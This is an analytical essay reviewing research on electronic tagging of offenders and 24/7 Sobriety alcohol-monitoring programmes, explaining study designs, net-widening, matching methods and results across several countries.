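Prisoners could be released early on a tagged curfew only if their sentence was at least three months. *The effect of early release of prisoners on Home Detention Curfew* (Marie, Moreton and Goncalves) compared 38,624 people whose sentences were within four weeks of that threshold. Just above it, the share released on a tag was 21 percentage points higher and reoffending was 0.9 points lower. The estimated reduction in reoffending from release on a tag was therefore about four points after one year (0.9 divided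 by 0.21). The estimate after two years was 2.6 points, and either result could easily be due to chance.

Someone with a three-month sentence normally spent six weeks in prison. With a tag, he spent four weeks in prison and two at home, so the study measures the effect of replacing the last two weeks of a short prison stay with a tag. Such a small change is unlikely to have a large effect on anyone's life. The reoffending count also included people recalled for breaking their curfew, who made up 8 percent of everyone released on the scheme, while only 2 percent returned to prison for a new crime. Without the curfew cases, the tag would look somewhat better.

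A Nordic reform that let prisoners sentenced after a certain date apply to leave early on a tag had a similarly modest result. *Early Prison Release with Electronic Monitoring* (2025), from NSfK, the Nordic countries' research council for criminology, reports no clear effect on reoffending or work for the average prisoner, though people who had no job before prison were less likely to return to prison.

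These are the exceptions to the rule that tags beat prison, but they are not failures. If someone can go home two weeks early without committing more crime, he gets that time at home and the prison gets a free bed. Marie and colleagues cite a cost of £1,300 for 90 days on the curfew, compared with £6,500 in custody.

| Place | What the tag replaced | What chance or law decided | Result with the tag |
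|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Prison before trial | Judge on duty | Return to detention 11–16 points lower after about three years |
| New South Wales | Prison for up to 18 months | Judge in the courtroom | Reoffending 22 points lower after five years, 11 after ten |
| France | Short prison sentence | When tags reached the court | Reconviction 6–7 points lower after five years |
| Norway | Prison | When tags became available | Reoffending about 15 percent lower after two years |
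| Sweden | Prison for up to three months | Reform date and sentence length | Less reoffending, more work |
| England and Wales | Last weeks of a sentence | Three-month threshold | Reoffending 4 points lower after one year, possibly by chance |
| Nordic early release | Last part of a sentence | Date of sentence | No clear average effect |

### Jail, tag or release in Cook County

All of these studies compare tagging with prison. A judge deciding on bail in Chicago has a third choice, which is to release the defendant without a tag. This makes the method harder to use, as an example with invented numbers shows.

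| Per 100 defendants | Released | Tagged | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Judge B | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Judge C | 45 | 25 | 30 |

Judges B and C both tag 25 people. Judge B tags 15 people whom Judge A would have jailed, and Judge C tags 15 whom Judge A would have released. Comparing B with A shows the effect of a tag in place of jail, and comparing C with A shows the effect of a tag in place of freedom. A study that looked only at how often each judge used tags would mix the two effects and could not estimate either one.

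*Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera, 2022) developed a way to separate them, using the near-random assignment of judges in the county's bond courts. Tags led to more low-level misconduct before trial than jail did, as expected, since people in jail have few chances to misbehave outside it. But tagged defendants had better case outcomes and caused less harm through later crime, with each new offence weighted by its estimated cost.

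Compared with defendants released without a tag, tagged defendants missed fewer court dates and had fewer new cases for low-level crimes. They also had more new cases for breaking the terms of their bond, a charge they would have been much less likely to face without the tag. Rivera concludes that a tag is probably an adequate substitute for jail, but that it isn't clear whether it prevents enough serious crime to justify using it on people who would otherwise go free. The doubt is greatest for the defendants judges are most inclined to release.

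The rise in violations matches the American supervision trials, but Rivera also found some reduction in minor crime. Two English results are more favourable to supervision in the community. The matched study from ADR UK found a lower breach rate among tagged offenders, and the study of the 2015 change that made supervision compulsory after short sentences has since found that supervision reduced reoffending. The second study concerns supervision by probation officers, not tagging, but it is evidence against any general claim that watching people who would otherwise be free achieves nothing.

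### What the gain over prison comes from

The difference between a tag and prison has two parts:

tag − prison = (home without a tag − prison) + (tag − home without a tag)

The first bracket is the effect of staying out of prison and the second is the effect of surveillance. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, the first effect alone can produce a large drop in reoffending, and a strap with no electronics would do nearly as well as a working tag. Every study that compares only tags with prison measures the sum of the two effects.

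Several findings suggest that avoiding prison accounts for much of the benefit. Danish offenders who do community service wear no tag, and *Inequality Before the Law* (2024) cites studies linking both community service and tagging to better outcomes than prison. The Swiss trial compared the two directly and found no clear difference. The gains in New South Wales lasted for years after the tags came off. The likelier reason seems to be that offenders kept a job or a marriage through the sentence, though surveillance could have left them with better habits. Where prisoners had already served most of their time, as in England, a tag made little difference.

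The evidence for avoiding prison is particularly clear in Argentina, because the tag there came with no job training, drug treatment or other programme. But Argentine prisons were unusually bad, with overcrowding, riots and a lack of food, so tagging might have much less benefit where prisons are better.

Evidence from Norway complicates the explanation that tagging reduces reoffending by sparing people the harm of prison. Williams and Weatherburn's working paper cites research there that found imprisonment reduced reoffending. If prison helps some Norwegians, and tagging works better than prison for similar people, then avoiding the harm of prison can't be the whole explanation. But the research on imprisonment and Andersen and Telle's study of tagging may concern different people. Andersen and Telle's estimates were largest for people who had not recently been unemployed, who had the most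 to lose from imprisonment, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

In France the gains were largest for people who received home visits from officers or had to work while tagged. Henneguelle and colleagues take this as a sign that both rehabilitation and deterrence matter, and they warn that the shorter, lighter supervision of later years may work less well. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the result is stronger evidence for visits and jobs than for the tag. Officials may also have required work from people who were already more employable.

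Subgroup results are a poor guide here. In France, offenders who had been in prison before gained more from tags, while in Norway those who had not been in prison gained more. NSfK found benefits for people with no previous job, but the Norwegian estimates pointed the other way. Some of this could reflect real differences between countries, but dividing a sample often enough will also produce a group that did well by chance.

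Di Tella and Schargrodsky also compared men within the tagged group. Of those who had spent a larger share of their detention on the tag, 9.8 percent reoffended, against 16.6 percent of those who had spent a smaller share, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for other differences between the men. Even a significant result wouldn't show whether the tag itself or less time in prison reduced reoffending, because for a man in detention every extra month on a tag is also a month less in prison.

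To separate the effect of the tag from the effect of avoiding prison, a study would have to follow comparable groups in prison, at home with a tag and at home without one. Courts would probably not randomise who goes to prison, but they could randomise who gets a tag among people they had already decided not to lock up. Half could have a curfew with a tag and half the same curfew without one. Researchers would then have to count crimes that both groups were equally likely to be caught for, and count curfew breaches separately.

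Rivera's study comes closest so far, but we can't subtract one of its results from the other. Defendants whom judges are torn between tagging and jailing are presumably riskier than those they are torn between tagging and releasing. A tag could prevent a lot of crime by the first group and almost none by the second, or the reverse.

### Net-widening decides which evidence applies

A tag in place of prison and a tag in place of freedom use the same device, software and monitoring centre. They differ in what the judge would have done if tags did not exist, which no one records.

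Tagging schemes tend to take in people they were not meant for. Norway introduced its scheme to divert people from prison, as Andersen, Hyatt and Telle (2020) explain in *Exploring the unintended consequences of implementing electronic monitoring on sentencing in Norway*. Yet Andersen and Telle saw signs that once tags were available, courts gave more people the kind of sentence that qualified for one. Some of them would probably have received a lighter sentence before. This harms those people and biases the research, because adding lower-risk people to the tagged group makes tags look more effective than they are.

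American bail courts have used tags very widely. According to a review published by Cook County (2022), the county had come to rely on them as a main way of releasing people before trial, far more than other justice systems had. Los Angeles County had 24 people on pretrial tags in 2015 and 1,284 in 2021, according to UCLA Law's *Electronic Monitoring in Los Angeles*. This growth doesn't prove net-widening, since all the new wearers might otherwise have been in jail, but showing that they would have been would take a matching fall in the number of people in jail. In 2020 only 45 percent of people tagged through one of the county's release programmes completed it, and for anyone who would otherwise have gone home without conditions, the tag added a new way to fail.

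A fall in total imprisonment can hide the tagging of people who would otherwise have been free. Suppose a state tags 1,000 people, of whom 200 would have spent six months in prison and 800 would have been free. The tags prevent 1,200 months of imprisonment. If officials jail a tenth of all wearers for three months over violations, that adds back 300. The state can truthfully report that tagging has cut imprisonment by 900 months, although four out of five wearers are under tighter control than they would have been without it.

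Net-widening can also make effective tags look useless. Di Tella and Schargrodsky discuss a study from the US state of Georgia, where violent offenders on tags reoffended about as often as others released without them. If officials had tagged the more dangerous offenders, equal rates could mean that the tags worked.

One way to limit net-widening is to require judges by law to compare a tag with the alternatives. Illinois now lets judges order a tag before trial only if a lighter condition would not be enough, and they must review the decision every 60 days. Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring* found that the success of the reforms varied a lot, and that people on tags still had trouble getting permission to leave home for things like work.

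As tagging grows in England and Wales, the same question will arise of whether tags are replacing prison or freedom. Gormley and Hamilton (2025), in a bulletin for the Sentencing Academy, report that in mid-2025 only 3 percent of people serving court orders in the community wore a tag. If the thousands of extra tags each year go to people who would have been in prison, the results from Sweden and New South Wales are a fair guide. If they go to people among the other 97 percent, the Chicago results are a better guide, and the ministry should expect more breaches and should not count on much less crime. It could find out which is happening by checking whether prison sentences fall in each court as tags rise.

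## Matched comparisons and the systematic review of tagging

Most of the studies that relied on which judge was on duty, or on a change in the law, compared tags with prison. Evidence on adding a tag to a community sentence, or to release from prison, comes largely from matching, in which researchers look for people without tags who resemble the people wearing them and compare how many in each group reoffend.

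### Pairing people who look alike

Pairing people by age and sex is easy. Pairing them by 51 characteristics is much harder, because hardly anyone has an exact twin. ADR UK, a research programme that works with government records, faced this problem in its study of curfew tags, which Ian Brunton-Smith of the University of Surrey carried out. The usual solution is a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone with characteristics *x* gets a tag:

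*e*(*x*) = Pr(tag | *X* = *x*)

Researchers estimate each person's chance of being tagged from the records of everyone who might have had a tag, then pair each wearer with an untagged person whose estimated chance was almost the same. The two people in a pair may be quite different, since a young shoplifter and a middle-aged man convicted of assault might both have had a 15 percent chance of a tag. But across thousands of pairs, the two groups should contain about the same proportions of shoplifters, young men and people with long records.

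This works only if the score takes in everything that affects both who gets a tag and who reoffends. A judge sees things that never reach a database, such as whether the defendant's sister has come to court and offered him a room. If a trait like this is missing from the data, the tagged group can do better or worse even when the tag has no effect at all. The size of the error is

(share of tagged people with the trait − share of matched people with it) × (reoffending rate with the trait − rate without it)

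Suppose 30 percent of people with a stable home reoffend, and 60 percent of people without one do. If 70 percent of the tagged group and 35 percent of the matched group have a stable home, the error is 0.35 × (−0.30), or −0.105, so a tag with no effect would appear to cut reoffending by 10.5 percentage points.

The error goes the other way when officials tag the people they worry about most. To judge a matched study, we therefore need to know who chose the wearers and why. ADR UK found no existing research on why judges add tags to community sentences, so it matched people mainly on characteristics known to predict crime.

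### What the systematic review found

In *A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders* (2020), Belur, Thornton and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and pooled the results of 18. Overall, the results favoured tagging, but the effect was statistically significant only in studies that reported hazard ratios, not in those that compared proportions.

A proportion is the share of people who have reoffended by the end of the study. A hazard ratio compares how fast people who have not yet reoffended do so in each group, so it takes account of timing. Suppose 2 percent of people who are still crime-free reoffend each month, and a tag halves this rate for six months, then comes off and has no further effect.

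| Time since the start | Reoffended, no tag | Reoffended, tag for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| 24 months | 38.4% | 34.6% |

The tag cuts reoffending almost in half while people wear it, but a study that only counted how many people had reoffended after two years would find a gap of less than four percentage points. With 200 people in each group, that gap would probably not be statistically significant. A study that also measured when people reoffended would be more likely to detect the effect, because the tagged group reoffended later.

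Hazard ratios also handle incomplete follow-up better. If officials send a man back to prison in the second month for missing his curfew, a simple proportion may count him as someone who did not reoffend. An analysis of timing can end his follow-up on the day he returns to prison.

The split in the review is therefore consistent with the idea that tagging delays crime more than it prevents it. But only five studies measured time to reoffending, according to ADR UK, and they may differ from the other studies in ways unrelated to the outcome they measured.

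The 18 studies also had mixed results, with four finding significant reductions in reoffending and two finding significant increases. The studies cover different groups of wearers and compare the tag with different alternatives, so their average doesn't answer any particular policy question. *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project* (Sinclair and McAlonan, 2025) quotes the review's results for several subgroups as odds ratios. The odds of reoffending are the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who don't, and here a ratio above 1 favours the tag. The last column converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that 40 percent of people would reoffend without a tag.

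| Studies | Odds ratio (95% range) | Would reoffend with a tag |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 1.17 (0.79–1.75) | 36% |
| Sex offenders | 2.41 (1.66–3.49) | 22% |
| High-risk offenders | 1.03 (0.54–2.10) | 39% |
| In place of prison after conviction | 1.41 (1.08–1.85) | 32% |
| Before sentence | 0.88 (0.52–1.48) | 43% |
| After release from prison | 1.46 (0.83–2.56) | 31% |

The result for tags used instead of prison agrees with the natural experiments. The estimate for tags after release is slightly larger but much less certain, so its lack of statistical significance does not show that tags fail there.

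The striking figure for sex offenders has the weakest support. College of Policing's *Electronic tagging for sex offences* reports that twelve of the studies looked at sex offenders, but only three, all from the United States, gave enough information to pool. The College, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, rates the quality of this evidence as very strong because of how carefully the reviewers searched, checked and analysed the studies. Even with that care, three American studies can't be a safe guide to the effect of tagging in England.

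### Florida and New Zealand

One of the best-known American studies, published by Bales and colleagues in 2010, found that electronic monitoring in Florida reduced the likelihood of failure under community supervision by about 31 percent compared with other forms of supervision, according to ADR UK. The effect was weaker for violent offenders than for people convicted of sex, drug or property crimes. Among the wearers, 54 percent told the researchers that they wanted to follow the rules because they felt watched. That is some evidence of deterrence, though people under supervision have reason to give that answer.

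Bouffard and Butler (2024) found the reverse among people on probation in one American state. Those with GPS tags were 19 percentage points less likely to complete their supervision than those without any tag. The tags may have exposed more violations, or given people more ways to fail. Officials may also have given GPS tags to the people most likely to fail, in ways the data didn't capture.

Hawkes and colleagues (2023) studied men leaving prison in New Zealand, which is reported to use more electronic monitoring per head than any other country. They compared men on GPS tags with similar men monitored in other ways, over two years. The men without GPS had about twice the odds of a new violent crime (an odds ratio of 2.06) and nearly twice the odds of a new non-violent crime (1.92). The researchers found no significant difference in breaches of release conditions, which are themselves crimes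 in New Zealand.

The American trials of intensive supervision found almost the opposite, with technical violations rising and crime staying level. This result is among the most favourable for GPS anywhere. The effect may have been larger while men were wearing the tags, because some wore one for only part of the two years. But the study compares GPS with other monitoring, and as in any matched study, officials may have had reasons for choosing who got GPS that the records omit.

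### Curfew tags in England and Wales

ADR UK's study is by far the largest of three recent English evaluations. It covers community orders, which are sentences served under probation supervision, and suspended sentences, which are prison terms that offenders serve only if they break certain conditions. All the tags used radio frequency to enforce a curfew.

Between April 2016 and March 2017, 10,169 people in the study began a community order with a tagged curfew. Within a year, 40 percent of them had reoffended, compared with 51 percent of 9,932 matched people. ADR UK then repeated the comparison using court records and extended it to sentences that began between 2014 and 2018.

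| Sentence | What the researchers counted | Tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community order, 2016–17 | Caution or conviction, crime within a year | 40% | 51% |
| | Court conviction only, same people | 44% | 49% |
| Suspended sentence, 2016–17 | Caution or conviction, crime within a year | 32% | 40% |
| | Court conviction only, same people | 31% | 35% |
| Community order, 2014–18 | Court conviction, crime in first 83 days | 17% | 22% |
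| | Court conviction, crime in the year after the order | 39% | 38% |
| Suspended sentence, 2014–18 | Court conviction, crime in first 140 days | 15% | 18% |
| | Court conviction, crime in the year after the order | 30% | 33% |

The 83 and 140 days are the median times that people wore the tag.

When ADR UK switched from police to court records for the same people, the gap roughly halved, from eleven points to five. Police records include cautions, which never reach a court, while court records include some offences that police records omit, mostly motoring offences such as driving without insurance. ADR UK treats the two results as consistent, and both do show a fall. But the different lists of offences don't obviously explain why the gap should shrink so much. Until someone explains the difference, "five to eleven points" is a fairer summary than either number.

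Before matching, tagged people on community orders had more past theft convictions than untagged people (1.27 on average, against 0.73) and had been to prison more often, so judges had not simply tagged the safest people. ADR UK could also add probation officers' assessments of problems such as housing, drug use and attitudes for about half of all offenders, and the gap during tagging stayed about the same. This is decent evidence against the explanation in my example of the sister with a spare room, although some of the assessments may have been more than a year old.

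ADR UK also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with imaginary tags assigned at random by computer. The imaginary tags had no effect, so the method doesn't produce a benefit where none exists. But the test can't detect bias from hidden reasons behind judges' choices, because random assignment removes those reasons.

Everyone in the tagged group also had a curfew, so the study measures the two together. It can't show whether an unmonitored curfew would have done as well.

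### GPS tags after theft, burglary and robbery

The GPS scheme for people leaving prison after sentences for theft, burglary or robbery gave officials much less choice over who was tagged. From 2021, adults sentenced to a year or more had to wear a tag for up to 12 months if they went to live in a participating police area. Sinclair and McAlonan compared 500 tagged men with 1,208 similar men who went to live elsewhere. A man's address largely decided whether he was tagged, so an officer's hunch about him had little influence.

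Within a year of release, 26.2 percent of the tagged men had reoffended, compared with 33.2 percent of those who were not tagged. The difference is seven points, with a margin of error from two to 12 points. The tagged men also committed a third fewer offences per head.

This design's weak point is that the areas themselves may differ. The ministry invited police forces partly because they already worked closely with probation on likely reoffenders. Sinclair and McAlonan matched areas on local conditions such as house prices and pub density, and got similar results when they used local reoffending rates instead.

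The study also left out 45 men whose monitoring began more than two weeks after release. Homelessness was an important reason for such delays, and men in the comparison areas had no tag to wait for, so no equivalent rule excluded them. Matching on housing should have limited the resulting bias. As a rough check, if 31 of the 45 had been matched, in line with the rate for everyone else, and 60 percent of those 31 had reoffended, the tagged group's rate would have been about 28 percent, and the gap five points instead of seven.

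The scheme did not lead to more punishment for technical violations. In a slightly different sample, 62.6 percent of the tagged group returned to prison on recall, compared with 62.0 percent of the matched group, and formal warnings were equally common in both. One likely reason is that trail monitoring adds a lot of surveillance but few new rules to break.

It also takes a lot of staff time. Using standard timings for each task, Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that prison and probation staff spent 140,000 hours on the scheme in three years, mostly checking location data. They also estimate that it prevented about 1,200 offences, so staff spent nearly 120 hours for each offence prevented. They leave open whether the benefits to society outweigh the costs.

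### Tags for domestic abuse perpetrators

The least encouraging results come from a scheme that began in the Midlands in August 2023 for prison leavers at risk of committing domestic abuse. Foster and Youle (2026), in *Electronic Monitoring of Domestic Abuse Perpetrators on Licence*, compared 225 people on the scheme with 225 matched people. They call their method experimental because it was new, but nobody assigned the tags at random.

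Convictions take at least 18 months to show up in the statistics, so Foster and Youle used intelligence reports of domestic violence on a national police database. The Home Office team that counted the reports didn't know who had worn a tag. During the tagging period, 44 percent of the tagged group had at least one recorded incident, against 40 percent of the matched group. The four-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from tagging lowering the share by five points to raising it by 13. The tagged group had fewer incidents in total, 173 against 195.

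This comparison probably makes the tag look worse than it is. Probation officers decide who is tagged, and the matched group was drawn from eligible people whose officers had not imposed a tag, for example because they thought it unnecessary. If those officers judged danger well, the tagged group was more dangerous to begin with. Victims may also be more willing to report someone when location data can support their account.

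The sample was also small and unusual. Foster and Youle started with 1,925 completed orders and dropped about half because those orders lacked a complete, recent risk assessment. The police reports covered violence and threats but not emotional abuse or coercive control. Foster and Youle say it is too early to draw conclusions, and a fuller evaluation is due.

Staff were more positive. Of 155 probation officers who had used the scheme, 64 percent said it helped them manage the risk of abuse from day to day. They could be right even if the number of incidents didn't change, since location records can show that someone is lying about where he has been. Only three victims completed the survey, so it reveals little about whether victims felt safer. The scheme has grown anyway, to 2,700 people at the end of March 2026.

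### While the tag is on, and afterwards

Lower reoffending during tagging could mean that the tag deterred people, that the curfew kept them indoors, or that judges had picked people who were less likely to offend. Deterrence and confinement should mostly stop working once the tag comes off, but a gap caused by selection should last.

ADR UK's monthly police figures allow a rough test. In the first three months of a community order, when most people were wearing their tags, the tagged group committed 43 percent fewer offences than the matched group. In months seven to 12, when most tags were off, it still committed 21 percent fewer. If the later gap is entirely due to selection, the early effect of the tag and curfew is

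1 − (0.57 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 0.28

or about 28 percent fewer offences. That would still be a large effect. It is an underestimate if the tags had some lasting benefit. It is an overestimate if more of the matched group had gone to prison by then, because that would have narrowed the later gap.

The court records suggest that selection played a smaller part. In the year after a community order ended, the two groups had almost the same reconviction rate, as we would expect if the tag worked only while it was on. ADR UK suggests that some people may have postponed their crimes. Prison complicates this comparison too. By the end of the order, 31 percent of the matched group had a new conviction, compared with 24 percent of the tagged group. If half of those seven extra people in every 100 spent the next year in prison, and nearly all of them would otherwise have reoffended, the matched group's rate that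 year would have been about three points higher without prison. So the court records can't rule out a small lasting benefit.

After suspended sentences, the tagged group did stay three points lower for a year. ADR UK can't explain why a tag would have a lasting effect after one type of sentence and not the other, and advises caution.

The GPS scheme offers the best evidence of deterrence. Trail monitoring doesn't keep anyone at home, so if the seven-point fall is real, something other than confinement caused it. The men were right to think that police could check their movements, but few were caught that way. By the end of 2024 the police had received 31,963 reports placing tagged people near a crime, which had led to only 237 recorded charges or summonses, some of them wrongly credited to the scheme. If the tags deterred people, they did so mainly because the wearers believed they could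 be caught. The evaluation can't show whether the effect lasted, since the typical man spent about half of the follow-up year on the scheme.

For curfew tags, knowing the hour of each offence would help to separate the explanations. If the curfew works by keeping people at home, offending should be lower at night and hardly different at noon. If judges picked safer people, it should be lower by about as much at both times. ADR UK's published figures break offences down by month and type, but not by hour.

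The curfew results support the National Audit Office's view that the evidence for radio-frequency tags is favourable but incomplete. Reoffending is lower during a tagged curfew across several methods and data sources, but the results for the following year depend on the type of sentence and the records used.

The largest evaluation studied people serving court sentences in the community, who make up only about 15 percent of those now on tags in England and Wales. None of the three evaluations looked at people on court or immigration bail, a group more than three times as large. The closest evidence in Belur and colleagues' review is the estimate for tagging before sentence, which leans slightly towards more reoffending but is too uncertain to show whether tagging increases or reduces it.

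## Sobriety programmes and swift sanctions: early success and failed replication

One large American programme began with people on bail, and most of its participants wear no tag. In 2005 South Dakota's attorney general, Larry Long, started a pilot in five counties for people arrested for drink-driving more than once. Courts often ordered such people not to drink, but hardly anyone enforced the order. Long's programme, 24/7 Sobriety, required them to take a breathalyser test at a test site every morning and evening. Anyone who failed was jailed immediately, usually for a night or two, then released on the same conditions. Missing a test also meant jail. The programme did not require treatment.

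Judges soon extended the programme to other offences, such as domestic violence, and to people already convicted. In 2006 the state added alcohol tags, partly for people who lived too far away to drive in twice a day. By the end of 2010 more than 17,000 of the state's 825,000 residents had taken part, including over a tenth of men aged 18 to 40 in some counties (Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues, 2013, *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations*).

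### Why one night in jail might deter more than a month

The programme rests on the old idea that deterrence depends on how certain, quick and severe a punishment is. Ordinary probation usually relies on severity. Officers rarely test for alcohol, and a violation has to go back to court, where a judge may or may not act weeks later, but the punishment can be long when it comes.

A simple model shows how a small penalty could work better. Let *p* be the chance that breaking a rule leads to punishment, *S* the length of the punishment in days, and *D* the delay in days. For someone who cares much more about today than next month, the threat feels roughly as large as

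*V* = *pS* ÷ (1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures impatience. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. Midgette, Kilmer and colleagues (2020), in *A Natural Experiment to Test the Effect of Sanction Certainty and Celerity*, cite research that finds it especially marked among drunk drivers and people dependent on drugs.

Suppose ordinary probation carries a 5 percent chance of 30 days in jail two months from now, and 24/7 carries a 90 percent chance of one day in jail at once. To a perfectly patient person, ordinary probation is the bigger threat, at 1.5 expected days in jail against 0.9. If *k* is 0.05, so that a penalty 20 days away feels half as bad as one today, the threat from ordinary probation shrinks to under 0.4 days, and the threat from 24/7 is more than twice as strong. These numbers are invented, and a small enough *k* would reverse the result.

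The model leaves out a drawback of speed. In Long's pilot, people spent about 24 hours in jail before they saw a judge, so someone with a false positive served the punishment before anyone heard their explanation. Jailing people this quickly is easier to defend after a breath test, which staff can repeat a few minutes later, than after a signal that needs interpreting.

### What happened when counties adopted it

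Counties joined at different times, which let Kilmer and colleagues compare changes in counties that had the programme with changes over the same months in counties that did not. They used monthly records for 66 counties from 2001 to 2010 and the model

E[*Yᵢₜ*] = exp(*αPᵢₜ* + *βXᵢₜ* + *γᵢ* + *δₜ*)

Here *Yᵢₜ* is the number of arrests or crashes in county *i* in month *t*, and *Pᵢₜ* is 1 if the programme was running there and 0 if not. *Xᵢₜ* includes factors such as unemployment and the number of police officers. The term *γᵢ* accounts for permanent differences between counties, and *δₜ* accounts for statewide changes in month *t*. The programme multiplies the expected count by *e* to the power *α*.

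| Outcome | Change with 24/7 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat drink-driving arrests | −12% | −21% to −2% |
| Domestic violence arrests | −9% | −18% to −1% |
| First-time drink-driving arrests | +6% | −5% to +18% |
| All traffic crashes | −2% | −6% to +2% |
| Crashes involving male drivers aged 18–40 | −4% | −9% to +1% |

First-time arrests did not fall, which supports the result. They should have fallen too if police in the participating counties had just been making less effort to catch drunk drivers. The estimated fall in repeat arrests stayed between 9 and 17 percent under different definitions, though in two of those checks the margin of error just included zero. Crash records, which depend less on police effort, also suggest an improvement, but the evidence is too weak to be conclusive. That is unsurprising, since participants cause only some of a county's crashes.

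A later study, *Criminal Deterrence* (Kilmer and Midgette, 2020), followed individuals arrested for a second or third drink-driving offence. Because judges decide who enters the programme, the researchers used its availability in the county of arrest as a natural experiment. A year later, participants' chance of rearrest or of losing their probation was 13.7 percentage points (49 percent) lower, which implies a drop from about 28 percent to about 14. The estimated chance was also lower after two and three years, but the precision of those estimates depended on the model.

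An earlier draft, Kilmer and Midgette's *Using Certainty and Celerity to Deter Crime* (2017), checks the two studies against each other. Only about a third of the eligible people in participating counties entered the programme. If that third accounted for the whole 12 percent fall in a county's repeat arrests, repeat arrests among participants should have fallen by about 36 percent, which is close to the results for individuals. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies rely on when the same counties joined, so anything else that changed at that time could have biased both.

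The rearrest figures omit the jail time that participants serve within the programme. In South Dakota a failed test is neither a crime nor a civil offence and does not go on a person's criminal record. According to the draft, 47 percent of participants failed or missed at least one test, and about 17 percent did so three times or more. A man who spent six nights in a cell but was never arrested for anything else counts as a success. Those nights may be a fair alternative to a long sentence, but nobody has counted how many participants serve in total.

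The programme's researchers also link it to fewer deaths. *Saving lives and reducing crime* (Kilmer, Midgette and Nicosia, 2024) reports a 4 percent fall in mortality in participating counties and, in a study of individuals, about half the risk of death over five years. The county figure seems too large to be an effect on participants alone. About 17,000 people had taken part by the end of 2010, under 3 percent of adults. Even if they had died as often as other adults and the programme had halved their deaths, total deaths would have fallen by little more than 1 percent. Heavy drinking raises participants' risk of death, but many are young, which lowers it. Perhaps relatives and other road users also benefited, or something else was improving in those counties. A newer analysis, *Association of 24/7 Sobriety Programs and Mortality in North and South Dakota* (Midgette, Nicosia and colleagues),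 finds lower death rates among men in both states but can't identify the mechanism.

### Other states

North Dakota began copying the programme in 2008. Midgette and colleagues found that drink- and drug-driving arrests fell by 9 percent in counties that adopted it, after allowing for an oil boom that had pushed such arrests up by 22 percent. In 2013 the state made the programme compulsory for repeat offenders. *Evaluation of North Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety Program* (McCartt, Solomon and colleagues, 2023) found that the average time second offenders spent in it rose from 58 days to 246, and their chance of going two years without another such arrest rose by 23 percent. But the same law raised fines and jail terms, so the programme can't account for all of the improvement.

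The most dramatic result comes from Montana. Midgette and Kilmer (2021), in *Can novel 'swift-certain-fair' programs work outside of pioneering jurisdictions?*, estimate that taking part in the state's sobriety programme cut drink-driving rearrests within a year by at least 80 percent. Only 356 of the 2,768 people in the study took part, and about nine of them were rearrested, so a few more rearrests would have changed the estimate considerably. Midgette and Kilmer note that the result would not be statistically significant under a stricter test that some economists now propose.

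Researchers tried to run a randomised trial in Utah by assigning the programme to some courts and not others. The trial failed, with 21 people in the programme and 77 outside it, apparently because officials used their own judgement about individual cases. One of the 21 was rearrested for drink-driving, against 16 of the 77. Mueller, Prince and colleagues (2021) found in *An Evaluation of Utah's 24/7 Sobriety Program* that this difference was not significant, and the people outside the programme already had longer criminal records. In the county that ran the programme, the overall rate of repeat drink-driving did not fall significantly compared with other counties either.

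So the results of 24/7 Sobriety have replicated reasonably well, at least in nearby states that are also largely rural. Much of the favourable evidence comes from one group of researchers, and none of it comes from a completed randomised trial.

### Device, sanction and willingness

These studies measure the combined effect of a test, a threat of immediate jail and often a reward, since many people join to get a restricted driving licence. People who will take a breath test twice a day to get a licence probably have a job to drive to. They also need money to take part. Midgette and Kilmer calculate that an average stay in the Montana programme cost a participant about $692 for breath tests, or $1,903 for a tag. Studies that use the programme's availability in a county, rather than individual participation, avoid much of this selection bias, but they still estimate the combined effect, including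 that of the licence.

The tag cannot explain the South Dakota results, because about 85 percent of participants did not wear one. North Dakota used tags for 62 percent of monitored days, compared with 30 percent in South Dakota, and arrests fell by a broadly similar amount. This is weak evidence that the choice of device matters little, because the states defined a failed test differently and the researchers did not count the same arrests in both.

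A tag may even weaken the sanction by delaying it. Someone who fails a breath test at the sheriff's office can be jailed immediately. A tag's readings lag behind the drinking, an analyst has to confirm them, and an officer then has to reach the wearer by phone. McCartt and colleagues note that prompt penalties are harder to deliver with remote monitoring. An AI supervisor that could interpret the readings reliably might shorten the delay, but it would also make it easier to jail someone before any person had looked at the evidence.

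Kilmer and colleagues say in their 2024 review that nobody knows how small the sanction could be, or whether four hours in a holding cell would be enough. A trial could measure what the monitoring method and the immediate sanction each contribute by randomly assigning people to a breath test or a tag, and separately to an immediate sanction or the ordinary court process.

### Counting sober days in England and Wales

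England and Wales adopted South Dakota's sobriety programme without its distinctive feature, which was that wearers who drink go straight to a cell. *Transferring 24/7 sobriety from South Dakota to South London* (Bainbridge, 2019) describes how Kit Malthouse, then London's deputy mayor for policing, heard about the programme from an American academic at a closed policing forum. London piloted alcohol tags from 2014, six years before the national roll-out began. *Alcohol Abstinence Monitoring Requirement (AAMR)* (Lightowlers, 2025) cites Bainbridge's finding that sanctions in the British version were no longer swift or certain.

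Officials have mostly judged the tags by compliance, which they calculate as

days with no confirmed violation ÷ days monitored

The result is usually about 97 percent. *A sobering success for alcohol monitoring requirements* (2022), from the courts service HMCTS, presents the figure as a success. A minister repeated it in January 2026 to an MP who had asked what share of alcohol alerts led to enforcement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Offenders* (2026).

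A high share of sober days doesn't show that the tag caused them. Courts are not supposed to impose the ban on people who are dependent on alcohol, and many people who commit crimes when drunk are sober most of the time. Even without a tag, a man who gets drunk every Saturday and on no other day is sober on 86 percent of days, and one who gets drunk twice a month is sober on 93 percent. Without knowing how often wearers drank before, we can't tell whether 97 percent is a large improvement or a small one. The share also counts only days when someone wore a working tag, so it leaves out any drinking after a person drops out.

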